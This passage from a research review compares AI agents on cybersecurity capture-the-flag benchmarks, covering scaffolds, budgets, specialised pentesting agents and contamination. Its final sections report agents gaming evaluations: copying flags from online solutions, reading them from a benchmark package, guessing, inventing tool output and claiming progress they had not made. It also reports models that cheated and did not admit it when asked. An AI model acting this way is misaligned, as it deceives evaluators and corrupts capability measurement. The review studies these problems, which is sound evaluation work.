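Zhang and colleagues then tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o in four scaffolds, with three attempts per task. In the standard scaffold, structured bash, the model writes a reflection, a plan and a thought before each command. In the second, it writes only the command. The third keeps a terminal open between turns, much as EnIGMA does. The fourth adds web search to the standard version.

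| Scaffold | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved of 40 | GPT-4o, solved of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Structured bash | 7 | 7 |
| Commands only | 6 | 5 |
| Open terminal | 8 | 4 |
| Web search | 8 | 6 |

The best scaffold differed by model. The open terminal tied for first when used with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but came last with GPT-4o. These differences could all be due to chance, since the largest is only three tasks, but the session logs show a possible reason for GPT-4o's result. A command typed into an open terminal doesn't run until the model also sends a newline, which is like pressing Enter. GPT-4o often left out the newline, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet always sent it. In one run, GPT-4o took eight more turns to send it, concluded in the meantime that the terminal was broken, and then left it out again.

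Written thoughts seem to have helped a little, as they had on InterCode-CTF. With them, GPT-4o solved two more tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one more. One task hides the two halves of a flag in different parts of a file. In a standard run, GPT-4o noted that the text it had decoded looked like only part of a flag, kept looking and solved the task. In all three commands-only runs, it submitted an incomplete answer.

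### The rise to 100%

The later scores come from Anthropic's tests of its own models. Anthropic published the *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and the *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A later card covers Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 3*, a page of third-party notes on that card, lists the pass@1 of four models, and another page of those notes gives the number of trials.

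| Model | Reported pass@1 | Trials per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.89 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.96 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 30 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 1.00 | 10 |

Anthropic used only 35 of the 40 tasks because of infrastructure constraints, according to the notes. If Mythos Preview had failed the other five, it would have scored 87.5% on all 40.

The figure for Opus 4.6 is less certain than the one for Mythos Preview. According to aiworld.eu, Opus 4.6 reached about 100% on pass@30, not pass@1. This could matter because a model that solves a task on one attempt in five has a 99.9% chance of solving it at least once in 30 attempts. The notes report all four models on the same measure, but someone may have mistaken 30 trials for pass@30, or the reverse.

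Either way, Cybench no longer separates Anthropic's best models. The same aiworld.eu article quotes the Opus 4.6 card's description of it as "no longer useful for tracking capability progression". For Mythos Preview, the blog post *claude mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) quotes a similar statement that the benchmark is "no longer sufficiently informative of current frontier model capabilities". The post also gives results on CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce 1,507 known weaknesses in real software. Mythos Preview scored 0.83 there and Opus 4.6 scored 0.67, although the two are tied on Cybench.

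Anthropic is reporting on its own products, but the outside test by Kassianik and colleagues gave a similar result, with GPT-5.5 at 94%.

### Newer models or better elicitation?

Claude 3.5 Sonnet provides the best evidence on how far elicitation alone could have raised the early scores. Researchers have run it on Cybench in at least eight scaffolds: the four from Zhang and colleagues, the original NYU agent, EnIGMA and two versions of D-CIPHER. It solved between 6 and 9 of the 40 tasks. GPT-4o solved five tasks in each of the original NYU agent, EnIGMA, D-CIPHER and its single attempt with Cybench's standard scaffold. On InterCode-CTF, a new scaffold had nearly tripled the same model's score.

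Extra attempts didn't help much either. With three attempts instead of one, GPT-4o solved seven tasks rather than five, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at seven. More turns barely helped the Qwen model that Wei and colleagues tested on Cybench.

The best elicitation published for Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the number of Cybench tasks it solved from seven to nine, while newer models solve nearly all of the benchmark's tasks. Most of the rise in Cybench scores therefore looks like model progress. InterCode-CTF probably differed because many of its picoCTF challenges need only a few correct steps, which GPT-4o could already work out when the scaffold let it. A better scaffold can't supply ideas that the model lacks, and in its first tests on Cybench, GPT-4o solved no task that had taken people more than 11 minutes.

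Some of the rise probably still comes from elicitation. Nobody has published results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the tens of millions of tokens that evaluators now allow, or for Mythos Preview with 15 turns and 6,000 tokens of input. The new models would surely do worse under the 2024 limits, since some solutions wouldn't fit within them. McFadyen and colleagues found that with large budgets, newer models solve tasks that older ones can't, so part of the gain comes from combining a newer model with a larger budget.

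It's also unclear how much Anthropic's scaffold changed between models. According to *Section 3*, Anthropic ran the models without extended thinking mode and gave them a "think" tool for reasoning between actions. The section doesn't specify a turn limit, a token budget, or whether the older models used the same agent. Some of the rise from 0.89 to 1.00 could therefore come from tuning the scaffold, but that rise is only a small part of the total increase since 2024.

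Contamination is harder to dismiss now than in 2024, because a model released in 2026 may well have been trained on published solutions to these older contests. Scores may therefore have risen more than ability.

### A median of 36% in August 2026

Milner and colleagues' results seem to contradict the claim that Cybench is saturated. They ran six recent models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen 3.7 Max and GLM 5.2) in D-CIPHER with its default settings and a limit of $3 per attempt. The median model recovered 79% of the flags on InterCode-CTF and 36% on Cybench. The models recovered some of these flags by unintended routes.

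The study's median of 79% on InterCode-CTF in a single attempt is easy to reconcile with the 95% from 2024 if the team included the broken challenges. The study's total of 240 challenges in four benchmarks is consistent with using all 100 from InterCode-CTF, and in one session the team describes, the agent couldn't download a challenge's file because the address no longer worked. If the 15 challenges that Turtayev and colleagues dropped had counted as failures, their agent would have scored 76% with one attempt, which is close to 79%.

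On Cybench, Anthropic's 100% is 64 percentage points higher than the 36% score. Repeated attempts can't explain the gap, because neither score depends on them. The 35-task subset explains at most 12.5 points, because Anthropic's score would still be 87.5% if its model failed all five missing tasks.

The mix of models explains some of the rest, because a median doesn't show how well the best model did. But three of the six models, or close relatives of them, did well in the plain agent that Kassianik and colleagues used. GPT-5.5 solved 94%, DeepSeek V4 Flash 86% and Claude Opus 4.8 74%. If GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had repeated those scores in D-CIPHER, and DeepSeek V4 Pro had matched V4 Flash, the median of the six would have been at least 37% even if the other three had solved nothing.

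GPT-5.5, the best model, probably solved no more than about 30 of the 40 Cybench tasks in D-CIPHER, or 75%, compared with 94% in a plain agent that had less money to spend. This estimate starts from the 44 challenges, out of 240 across the four benchmarks, that none of the six models solved. The median scores on the other three benchmarks imply that the best model on each missed at most 6 of 50 Hack The Box challenges, 7 of 50 in CTFTiny and 21 of 100 in InterCode-CTF. Those misses account for at most 34 of the 44, which leaves about ten Cybench tasks that every model failed, although some of the 47 runs that the team excluded as unusable could change the count.

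Budget could still matter, because D-CIPHER has several agents to pay for. In the 2025 tests by Udeshi and colleagues, D-CIPHER with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost an average of $0.52 per solved NYU challenge, or $0.36 without the planner. Running out of money was also the most common reason that model's runs ended. Claude Opus 4.8 may have been short of budget too in 2026, since its score in the plain agent was still rising steeply between $0.80 and $2.10. Budget is a less convincing explanation for GPT-5.5, which had solved 91.5% in the plain agent for $0.80 or less per run.

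The D-CIPHER design can't be the whole problem either. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it solved 44% of the Hack The Box challenges and 22.5% of Cybench. With the 2026 models, the median on Hack The Box nearly doubled to 87%, while Cybench reached only 36%. Something specific to Cybench seems to have gone wrong in these runs.

One possibility is that some of the target servers weren't working. The Hack The Box set contains only cryptography and reverse engineering tasks, which an agent can often solve with files alone. A quarter of Cybench is web and binary exploitation, which usually needs a live target. Milner and colleagues describe a Cybench run in which Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the website it was meant to attack and found no such service on the local network. If the same fault affected other tasks, it would have lowered every model's score. They don't say how many runs had this problem.

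The subset therefore accounts for up to 12.5 points of the gap. Weaker models, the shared budget, the scaffold and faulty servers account for the rest, but the published results don't show how much each contributed. The result is weak evidence that Cybench is still hard for the best models. A direct test would check that every server works, then run GPT-5.5 in D-CIPHER and in a plain agent with the same budget.

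### DeepRed

In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) report low scores on a different kind of challenge. Their benchmark, DeepRed, gives the agent a Kali Linux machine connected to a second machine that it has to break into. The agent usually needs to get an ordinary user's access and then become the administrator. The team chose ten challenges of low to moderate difficulty from the training site HackMyVM.

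In early tests, no agent got the final flag on any of the ten challenges, so the team divided each challenge into checkpoints, such as recovering a password or getting a first foothold. Language models then judged from the logs which checkpoints an agent had reached. The best of ten models, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, completed 35% of the checkpoints on average over three runs per challenge. The second-best completed 22% and the weakest 5%.

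The 35% isn't comparable with a Cybench score, because an agent can earn it without capturing any flags. It also doesn't show what the best models of April 2026 could do. The team excluded models that cost more than $5 per million input tokens or $10 per million output tokens, and the ten models it tested included no Claude model.

The limits on each run were also tight. Each agent had 60 steps, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max used 57 on average. It probably used about 3 million tokens per challenge, while AISI's recent tests allow up to 50 million. The paper gives 31.9 million per challenge, but that is probably the total for all ten challenges. At the listed price, 31.9 million tokens would cost about $40, and the paper puts the cost of running all ten models on all ten challenges at about $70.

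More steps might not have helped these models. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that agents made most of their progress in the first 20 steps and then tended to get lost. Some repeated failing commands, and others got in as an ordinary user and looked for the flag without trying to gain administrator access. Early agents on InterCode-CTF had similar problems, and newer models with larger budgets have since overcome many of them on other benchmarks.

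Switching to a plain agent would probably change the results less on DeepRed than it did on InterCode-CTF, because DeepRed's agent is already fairly plain. It uses one model in a loop with a terminal, Python, a filtered web search and a general prompt, and it pauses every five steps to reflect and plan. It would be more useful to rerun the benchmark with the same agent, the strongest models and a higher step limit, which Al-Kaswan and colleagues didn't do. They acknowledge that some models may perform better in another scaffold, but leave comparing scaffolds to future work.

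## Do specialised agents still beat plain ones?

On the 104 XBOW web challenges, the best specialised agents appear to solve slightly more per attempt than a plain agent with the same model, but switching to a newer model makes a bigger difference. Most of the evidence comes from a test that Dhakal and colleagues published in July 2026. They ran three ordinary coding agents on the benchmark and compared the strongest with two specialised systems, MAPTA and PentestGPT V2.

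### Three coding agents

Codex, OpenCode and Pi are coding agents, which use the usual agent loop to write and run software. None has security-specific parts, but attacking a website mostly means writing scripts that send requests and examine the replies, so a good coding agent already has most of what it needs. The team ran all three unmodified, using GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort.

For every run, the team started a fresh copy of the target, planted a new random flag and put the agent in a sandbox. From there, the agent could reach the target's web address but not the machine hosting it. No run could cost more than $0.75. A run counted as a success only if the flag appeared in the session record. Each agent made two passes through the benchmark, attempting every challenge once per pass.

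| Agent | First pass | Second pass | Solved in either pass | Solved in both | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 70 | 70 | 81 | 59 | $27.71 |
| OpenCode | 57 | 54 | 67 | 44 | $11.93 |
| Pi | 58 | 46 | 65 | 39 | $12.00 |

Codex's lead over both OpenCode and Pi in the first pass was statistically significant. Codex also cost more than twice as much, partly because the other two stopped sooner on challenges they were failing.

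Codex solved 70 challenges in each pass, but it solved 22 challenges in only one of the two passes. With that much variation, luck typically moves the total for a single pass by about three challenges in either direction.

### The architecture residual

To estimate what a specialised design adds, Dhakal and colleagues take its published score and subtract the plain agent's score with the same model. They call the difference the architecture residual:

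residual = published score − plain agent's average score per pass

| System | Model | Published score | Codex, average per pass | Residual | Codex, either pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPTA | GPT-5 | 76.9% | 67.3% | 9.6 points | 77.9% |
| PentestGPT V2 | GPT-5.2 | 85.0% | 79.8% | 5.2 points | 88.5% |

They treat a residual of up to 5 points as a practical tie, 5 to 15 points as a sign that the design may help, and more than 15 as a substantial advantage.

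Codex's total over two passes is higher than both published scores, but this doesn't contradict the residuals, which compare how often two agents succeed when each gets one try. The two-pass total gives Codex a second try that MAPTA didn't have. With GPT-5, Codex's second pass solved 11 of the 34 challenges it had missed in the first. If MAPTA also solved a third of its 24 failures on a second try, it would reach about 85%, well ahead of Codex's 77.9%. Two Codex passes also cost $55, compared with $21 for MAPTA's single pass. Still, an attacker who can afford to retry can solve as many challenges with the plain agent as MAPTA did in one pass.

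The residual also depends on which plain agent is used as the baseline. OpenCode averaged 53.4% and Pi 50.0%, which would raise MAPTA's residual to 23.5 or 26.9 points. Codex is the fairest baseline, because a specialised design is only worth building if it beats the best general-purpose agent. The gap between Codex and the other two is larger than either residual in the table, so the quality of a plain agent's scaffold can matter more than specialisation.

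### MAPTA ran as a single agent

David and Gervais (2025) describe MAPTA, a system with three roles, in *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web*. A coordinator plans the attack and can hand tasks to sandbox agents, which run commands in a shared container. Each sandbox agent keeps its own history, as D-CIPHER's executors do. A validation agent then checks every suspected weakness by trying to exploit it. David and Gervais credit this design with reducing false alarms and wasted effort.

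But MAPTA didn't use its multi-agent design on XBOW. David and Gervais explain that for CTF challenges the coordinator works alone with a command line and Python, and finding the flag replaces validation. They considered the XBOW websites simple enough for one agent. The 76.9% is therefore close to a plain-agent result, and the 9.6-point residual can't measure the value of multiple agents. Dhakal and colleagues nevertheless list multiple roles among MAPTA's components and credit its design with solving more challenges at a lower cost.

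The two agents did similar amounts of work. MAPTA averaged 25 commands per challenge, and Codex made about 24 tool calls.

Other differences could explain the remaining gap. MAPTA used GPT-5 at high reasoning effort instead of medium. It also received each challenge's description, which sometimes hinted at the weakness, while Dhakal and colleagues mention giving Codex only a web address. Luck may have contributed too, but luck alone would not usually produce a gap of ten challenges.

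MAPTA led overall, but not on every type of challenge. It solved 11 of the 13 challenges on template injection, in which a server runs a visitor's text as part of a page template, while Codex averaged 6.5. Codex did better on cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in another visitor's browser, solving an average of 16.5 of the 23 challenges to MAPTA's 13.

### PentestGPT V2

PentestGPT V2 did use its specialised parts on XBOW, so its residual is more informative. Deng, Liu and colleagues designed it after studying 200 failed runs of five older systems (*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, 2026). They attribute 42% of the failures to missing tools or knowledge, as when an agent had the right idea but got a command's syntax wrong. In the other 58%, the agent had what it needed but lost track of earlier findings, committed too early to one line of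 attack, or kept exploring without ever attacking.

For the missing tools and knowledge, the team added a tool layer. It gives the model documented interfaces to 38 security programs, checks its inputs before running them, and looks up reference material when the agent meets an unfamiliar service. For the planning failures, they added a memory that stores findings outside the model's context window, and a search over a tree of possible attacks. The search relies on a difficulty score for each branch of the tree:

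difficulty = 0.3 × H + 0.3 × (1 − E) + 0.2 × C + 0.2 × (1 − S)

All four inputs run from 0 to 1. H is the estimated number of remaining steps compared with other branches, E is the strength of the evidence, C is the share of the context window in use, and S is the success rate so far on that branch. The agent gathers more information when the combined score is above 0.6 and attacks when it is below 0.3. In between, the model decides. The agent abandons a branch if its score stays above 0.8 after three attempts.

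Suppose the agent has a plausible guess (E = 0.5) on the longest of its branches (H = 1), has used 40% of its context (C = 0.4), and a quarter of its actions on that branch have succeeded (S = 0.25). The difficulty is 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.08 + 0.15 = 0.68, so the agent keeps looking. If it then finds a working password, and this raises E to 0.9 and S to 0.5 and lowers H to 0.2, the difficulty falls to 0.27 and the agent attacks.

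Deng and colleagues tested the parts by adding them one after another to a simple agent with a command line. They used XBOW, 13 practice machines and a simulated company network with five computers. All results below are for GPT-5.2.

| Version | XBOW | Machines (of 13) | Network computers (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| + tool layer | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| + difficulty score and tree search | 77% | 11 | 3 |
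| + memory | 85% | 12 | 4 |

On these figures, the specialised parts add 31 points on XBOW. But Codex, with the same model and none of these parts, averaged 79.8%, 26 points more than the simple agent. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different copies of the benchmark and different limits, but the simple agent was clearly a weak baseline. It kept only the most recent part of its history, much like the 2023 scaffold that had lowered GPT-4o's score on InterCode-CTF. It therefore seems that a good general-purpose agent would also gain most of the 31 points.

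Even the remaining gap of 5.2 points is probably an overestimate, because the 85% is the best of three runs. Deng and colleagues report a mean of 83%, which is fairer to compare with Codex's average. That comparison leaves a gap of 3.2 points, or about three challenges, which is small enough to be luck and is a practical tie on the scale that Dhakal and colleagues propose.

Older specialised systems do worse than plain agents. Deng and colleagues ran five of them on XBOW with GPT-5, and each system's best of three trials scored between 40% and 49%. The plain agents Codex, OpenCode and Pi all averaged at least 50% with the same model. Deng and colleagues used the older systems' default settings, so the developers of those systems might have got higher scores.

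Deng and colleagues argue that these systems compensate for weaknesses that newer models no longer have. The original PentestGPT, for example, summarises its findings because early models could take in only a little text. Deng and colleagues support their argument by noting that the differences between the five systems shrink with better models. The spread roughly halves in relative terms between GPT-4o and GPT-5, but it falls only from 12 to 9 percentage points.

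They also claim that planning around difficulty adds value that better models can't replace. XBOW is a poor test of this, because its challenges typically need only one to three steps. The larger relative gain on the company network, where PentestGPT V2 took over four computers instead of two, is better evidence. Dhakal and colleagues tested only XBOW, so their results don't show whether Codex would also do well on longer attacks.

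### Security prompts

Dhakal and colleagues also tried to improve Codex with instructions about security testing. One version added detailed instructions to the task, and the other put them in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any task. Both versions scored lower than Codex with its own prompt.

| Prompt | First pass | Second pass | Either pass | Cost per pass |
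|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex's own | 70 | 70 | 81 | $27.71 |
| Detailed task prompt | 64 | 58 | 68 | $32.81 |
| Security system prompt | 60 | 68 | 75 | $32.28 |

There is no sign that either prompt helped. With the detailed prompt, the agent solved an average of nine fewer challenges per pass, about three times the difference that chance would typically produce between two such averages. With the system prompt, it solved an average of six fewer, which could be chance, and made 30% more tool calls.

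The prompts that helped GPT-4o on InterCode-CTF in 2024 gave it room to reason rather than security advice. GPT-5 already reasons before it answers, and Codex's developers have already tuned its prompt, so there is less for extra instructions to improve, and they may distract the agent. The result covers only two prompts and one model, so a better security prompt could still help.

### Newer models in the same agent

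Keeping Codex and its default prompt but changing the model raised the score more than any specialised design had.

| Model | Cost limit per challenge | Average per pass | Either pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | $0.75 | 67.3% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | $1.50 | 79.8% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | $5.00 | 92.3% | 95.2% |

Moving from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 added 12.5 points, and moving to GPT-5.5 added another 12.5, both more than the residuals of 9.6 and 5.2. With GPT-5.5, Codex, the plain agent, also passed the highest score that Deng and colleagues report for PentestGPT V2, which was 91% with Claude Opus 4.5. Nobody has published a result for PentestGPT V2 with GPT-5.5, so this doesn't show that Codex is the better design.

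The cost limit rose when the model changed, so the larger budget could explain part of the gain. Dhakal and colleagues checked this by counting only the GPT-5.5 successes that cost $0.75 or less, which left 89 challenges. They don't specify whether 89 is an average or a two-pass total, but either way it is more than the 81 that GPT-5 solved under the same limit. At $1.50, the count for GPT-5.5 is 93. If that is a two-pass total, it is barely more than GPT-5.2's two-pass total of 92. GPT-5.5 is clearly better than GPT-5, but its lead over GPT-5.2 on an equal budget is less certain.

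A more basic weakness of the comparisons with MAPTA and PentestGPT V2 is that Dhakal and colleagues took both scores from the earlier papers instead of running the systems themselves. They also had to repair about 40 of the 104 targets because the software was out of date. David and Gervais had repaired 43, so the two teams' copies may differ in ways that make some challenges easier or harder. XBOW is also public, so a newer model could have learned from solutions published online, although David and Gervais found none in 2025.

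### Other comparisons with the same model

In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of borrowed scores by building and running every design themselves. They chose 30 XBOW challenges, solved them by hand, and tested three designs with GPT-5 and the same tools. The first is a single agent. The second adds an evaluator, which scores each action before the agent takes it and can send it back for improvement. The third also has a planner, which explores the website and writes a plan before the attack starts. Each design attempted each challenge three times, with up to 50 steps per attempt.

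| Design | Solved at least once (of 30) | Solved every time | Successful runs (of 90) | Cost per challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 19 | 12 | 45 | $0.90 |
| With evaluator | 19 | 14 | 50 | $0.64 |
| With evaluator and planner | 19 | 16 | 53 | $0.59 |

The extra parts made the agent more reliable, raising its success rate per run from 50% to 59%, but the number of challenges it solved at least once stayed at 19. Planning also cut the cost by a third, although runs took almost three times as long. The single agent often wasted steps on plausible ideas that didn't work, while the agent with a planner stopped sooner when its plan was wrong.

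As in the Codex tests, the model mattered more. With GPT-4.1, the single agent solved only 9 of the 30 challenges in three runs.

Bouchari and colleagues also ran Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.5. It solved 19 challenges too, and they describe its performance as comparable. But Claude Code had only one attempt at each challenge, while the three GPT-5 agents solved between 15 and 18 per pass on average. Claude Code therefore did slightly better in a single pass, at about twice the cost of the agent with a planner. Because it used a different model, the result doesn't show which scaffold is better.

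*Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (Shao, Rani and colleagues, 2025), a New York University study, tested how different settings affect a single agent design. The researchers ran the multi-agent D-CIPHER scaffold with seven models on CTFTiny, a set of 50 challenges they selected from NYU CTF Bench. Scores ranged from 8% for Llama 4 Maverick to 76% for Claude Sonnet 4, so changing the model could change the result by 34 challenges.

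The team then varied the token limit and two settings that control the randomness of a model's word choices, temperature and top-p. Claude Sonnet 4 did best with a limit of 4,096 tokens and both randomness settings at 1.0, and the team concludes that more randomness helps strong models explore. But those values are D-CIPHER's defaults, and the best score in all three tests is the same 38 challenges, apparently from a single set of runs. One lucky set could therefore have produced all three peaks. With most other top-p values the model solved 32 to 34 challenges, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

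The token limit had a clearer effect on GPT-4.1, which fell from 20 solved challenges to 10 when the team doubled the limit to 8,192. A single setting can therefore change a score by more than either architecture residual. The study doesn't show whether D-CIPHER beats a plain agent, because the team tested no other scaffold. They say no alternatives were available, although earlier that year some of them had compared D-CIPHER with the original single-agent NYU scaffold.

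Other teams still change the model and the design together. *AWE* (Jaswal and Baghel, 2026) reports that its specialised web-testing agent solved 54 XBOW challenges (52%) with Claude Sonnet 4, and compares this with MAPTA's 80 with GPT-5. The gap could come from the model or the agent. In tests by Deng and colleagues, five older specialised systems scored 37% to 46% with Claude Sonnet 4, so AWE may improve on those. It is unknown whether AWE beats a plain agent with the same model.

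In *Mako*, Narisetty and Kore (2026) report the highest XBOW score so far. Their agent, which their company LaunchSafe sells as part of its security-testing platform, solved all 104 challenges. It ran mostly on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small and cheap model, and they conclude that having the right tools matters more than reasoning. But they built or improved about 50 of the agent's 180 tools during the same campaign, guided by its failures on the benchmark. The agent needed a median of only two turns for the hardest challenges and 7.5 for the easiest, as one would expect if some tools had been made to fit the hard ones. The result shows that tools can make up for a weaker model on challenges the developers have already studied. They report no score on new challenges and none for Gemini 2.5 Flash in a plain agent.

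## Did agents solve the challenges or find shortcuts?

An agent that submits a correct flag may have exploited the weakness, but it may also have remembered the flag from its training, found a published solution online, or read the flag in a file where someone left it by mistake. Researchers have found all of these shortcuts in agents' sessions, and they could explain high scores without hacking ability. In the most detailed audit so far, about one flag in six had no sign of a real solution, but fewer than one in fifty came from memory or online lookups.

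### Palisade's memory test

Turtayev and colleagues had reason to suspect contamination because their agent scored far higher than earlier agents with fairly similar designs, and because a version running on GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes submitted flags from other challenges when it got stuck.

To test for memory, they told the agent to submit a flag for each challenge without solving it, and allowed 12 turns. It got nine right, seven of them in one or two turns. The team took the quick successes as a sign that those seven challenges were straightforward. But speed doesn't separate the two explanations. An agent that remembers a flag can submit it on the first turn, and an agent that ignores the instruction can solve an easy challenge with one command and then submit the flag. The team doesn't report which of these happened. (Two of the seven are also copies of the same challenge.)

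The test also left unexplained one suspicious session in which the agent collected data from a different challenge's website and submitted the flag it found there. The website's address may have been in the model's training data. The team concluded that OpenAI's models had probably been trained on part of InterCode-CTF, but couldn't establish how much. They still believed that the gains from their scaffold were real.

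The nine flags are too few to explain the agent's record of 81 solved challenges out of 85. If it had remembered all nine, and those challenges were counted as failures, it would still have solved 72 of 85, or 85%. With the nine challenges excluded, it would have solved at least 72 of 76, or 95%, the same as the published score.

The model may have remembered more than those nine flags, since the test could detect only flags it could produce on request. A model may also remember how someone solved a challenge and carry out the same steps in the container, as an honest competitor would. A count of recalled flags would not include such cases.

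### Invented output and guessed flags

The EnIGMA paper describes a related problem that it calls soliloquizing. The model writes a command, but instead of waiting for the container to run it, the model continues its reply with made-up output. It may then base its next command or its answer on this output.

Soliloquizing normally lowers a score, because a made-up flag is almost always wrong. But it can raise the score if the model remembers the real flag and includes it in the output it invents. A correct flag that never appeared in any real output is therefore a sign that the model may have memorized it, although the model could also have worked it out by reasoning. Turtayev and colleagues considered both their own evidence on contamination and the EnIGMA team's inconclusive.

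Seah and colleagues saw similar behaviour in the two open-weight models that the government institutes tested. Model F guessed flags, made up how tools behaved and claimed progress it hadn't made, and it continued to do so after the scorer rejected its answer. Model E tended to present what it had made up under headings such as goal, method and result, which made it look more reliable.

Guessing doesn't seem to have raised scores on Cybench. In 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used a language model to search its test logs for cheating, and had people check the successful cases. All 14 models it compared for flag guessing tried to guess at least one Cybench flag, usually by combining words from the task description, but none guessed correctly. If these models had memorised many Cybench flags, some of the guesses should have been right.

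*CyberEvolver* (2026) checked successful runs on NYU CTF Bench for the same warning sign, flags that an agent had submitted before examining the target or that nothing in the earlier output supported. Agents usually inspected the files, ran tools and revised their approach before submitting a flag, and typically used hundreds of thousands of tokens. This is good evidence that they weren't simply recalling flags, but an agent following a remembered method would leave the same kind of record.

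### Old challenges and live contests

One way to rule out memory is to use challenges that nobody has published yet. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) entered agents in five online contests in 2025 while the contests were still running. The agents shared one team account to avoid crowding the public scoreboard. Software between the agents and the contest server kept a separate record for each agent and passed on only the first correct flag for each challenge, so an agent still had to solve challenges that another agent had already finished.

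The team tested three models in two scaffolds, with up to three attempts per challenge and about $3 per attempt. They ran the same combinations on 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench.

| Model | Scaffold | Live contests | NYU CTF Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | EnIGMA | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | D-CIPHER | 5.1% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | EnIGMA | 6.8% | 17.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | D-CIPHER | 5.7% | 12.8% |
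| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | EnIGMA | 5.1% | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | D-CIPHER | 5.1% | 10.6% |
| Average | | 6.3% | 14.4% |

Every combination did about twice as well or better on the old challenges. The NYU challenges date from 2017 to 2023, and all three models had training data from 2024 or later, so their training data could have included published solutions to any of these challenges.

The live challenges may simply have been harder. Lee and colleagues compared the contests using the weights that CTFtime, a contest-tracking website, gives to each event, and found them broadly similar. But each weight applies to a whole event, while a benchmark includes only the challenges that still work years later. The team acknowledges that it can't separate difficulty from contamination, so its conclusion that old benchmarks "inflate success rates" is stronger than this comparison supports. A cleaner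 test would be to run the same models on editions of the NYU contest held after the models' training data ended.

The team also tried to measure memory directly by prompting D-CIPHER to rely only on reasoning and not use any pre-trained knowledge of the challenge. GPT-4.1's score on the NYU challenges fell from 14.4% to 9.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 12.8% to 10.0%. Together, the two models solved 35 challenges instead of 49.

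Lee and colleagues read the drop as a sign of contamination, but a prompt can't make a model forget something. The instruction may also have discouraged the models from using ordinary security knowledge. Gemini solved only five fewer challenges, which is too small a difference to be statistically significant.

### Solutions on the web

An agent with internet access can look up what it doesn't remember. Lee and colleagues gave D-CIPHER a web search tool and told it to begin each challenge with a search, as human players often do. Its average score on the NYU challenges rose from 12.59% to 24.07%.

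Contestants normally search for background on a type of weakness, but for old challenges the search results also include complete solutions. The team found 71 cases of cheating in the logs. In 63 of them the agent copied the flag from an outside source, and in the other eight it followed someone's written solution. In one session, the agent installed a software package that the benchmark's makers had published and read the flag from it.

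Cheating could account for the entire gain from web search. With three models and 180 challenges, the scores correspond to 68 successes out of 540 without web search and 130 with it. If the 71 cases of cheating all led to separate successes, only 59 honest successes remain, fewer than the 68 without web search. Some of those cases may have failed or involved the same challenge twice, so the number of honest successes could be higher.

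Lookups were much rarer in CAISI's tests on Cybench, where agents could reach the internet through their ordinary tools but were not told to search. CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 used an online solution and one in which o3 did. It found none for the nine other models in that comparison, most of which were older. It estimates that agents solved at least 0.3% of Cybench runs by such cheating. The true share could be higher because the model that searched the logs may have missed some cases.

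More capable models may be better at finding shortcuts. AISI reports that every model it tested for cheating on its cyber tasks tried to cheat. It counts any action outside the scope of the task as cheating, not just looking up answers. The models didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked, and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI tested five models, and GPT-5.4 had a cheating rate of 14.1%. Subtracting that rate from a benchmark score wouldn't correct for cheating, because an attempt to cheat can fail.

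### Where 1,056 flags came from

The August 2026 audit by Milner and colleagues is the only large study to trace individual flags to their source. Their method, CTF-Abacus, examines the session record instead of just the final answer. They applied it to 1,435 runs by six models on 240 challenges, the same runs that produced the low Cybench score of 36%.

The method first lists the session's actions and their outputs. Two judge models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, separately label each step with a stage of an attack, such as gathering information, analysing a weakness or exploiting it. Using judges from two companies makes it easier to notice if one favours its own company's models. Software then finds the first place where the flag appears, and a judge identifies the first step, if any, that actually exploited the target. The flag's source, or provenance, follows from the order of these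 two events.

| Where the flag first appeared | Label | Flags |
|---|---|---|
| In output from the target, after an exploit | Genuine solve | 770 |
| In output from the target, with no exploit before it | Undemonstrated exploit | 151 |
| In an outside source | Looked up | 8 |
| Only in the model's own reasoning | Passed to human reviewers | 127 |

Human reviewers went through all 127 flags in the last group and judged that the model had worked out 115 of them from information it already had, for example by decoding a message without running a script. It had recalled nine from training. Of the remaining three, one was a lucky guess, one had leaked into the session, and one was unclear.

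Security researchers also checked 92 of the other results without seeing the method's verdicts. They agreed with those verdicts on 93.5% of the genuine solves and 86.7% of the undemonstrated exploits. Those percentages fit a sample with 15 or 30 undemonstrated exploits, so the check on that more doubtful category was small.

Across all four benchmarks, 72.9% of the recovered flags came with evidence of a real exploit. The share ranged from 62% on Cybench to 87% on CTFTiny, and InterCode-CTF had a median of 64% across the six models. Including the 115 flags that models had worked out in their reasoning raises the overall share to 83.8%.

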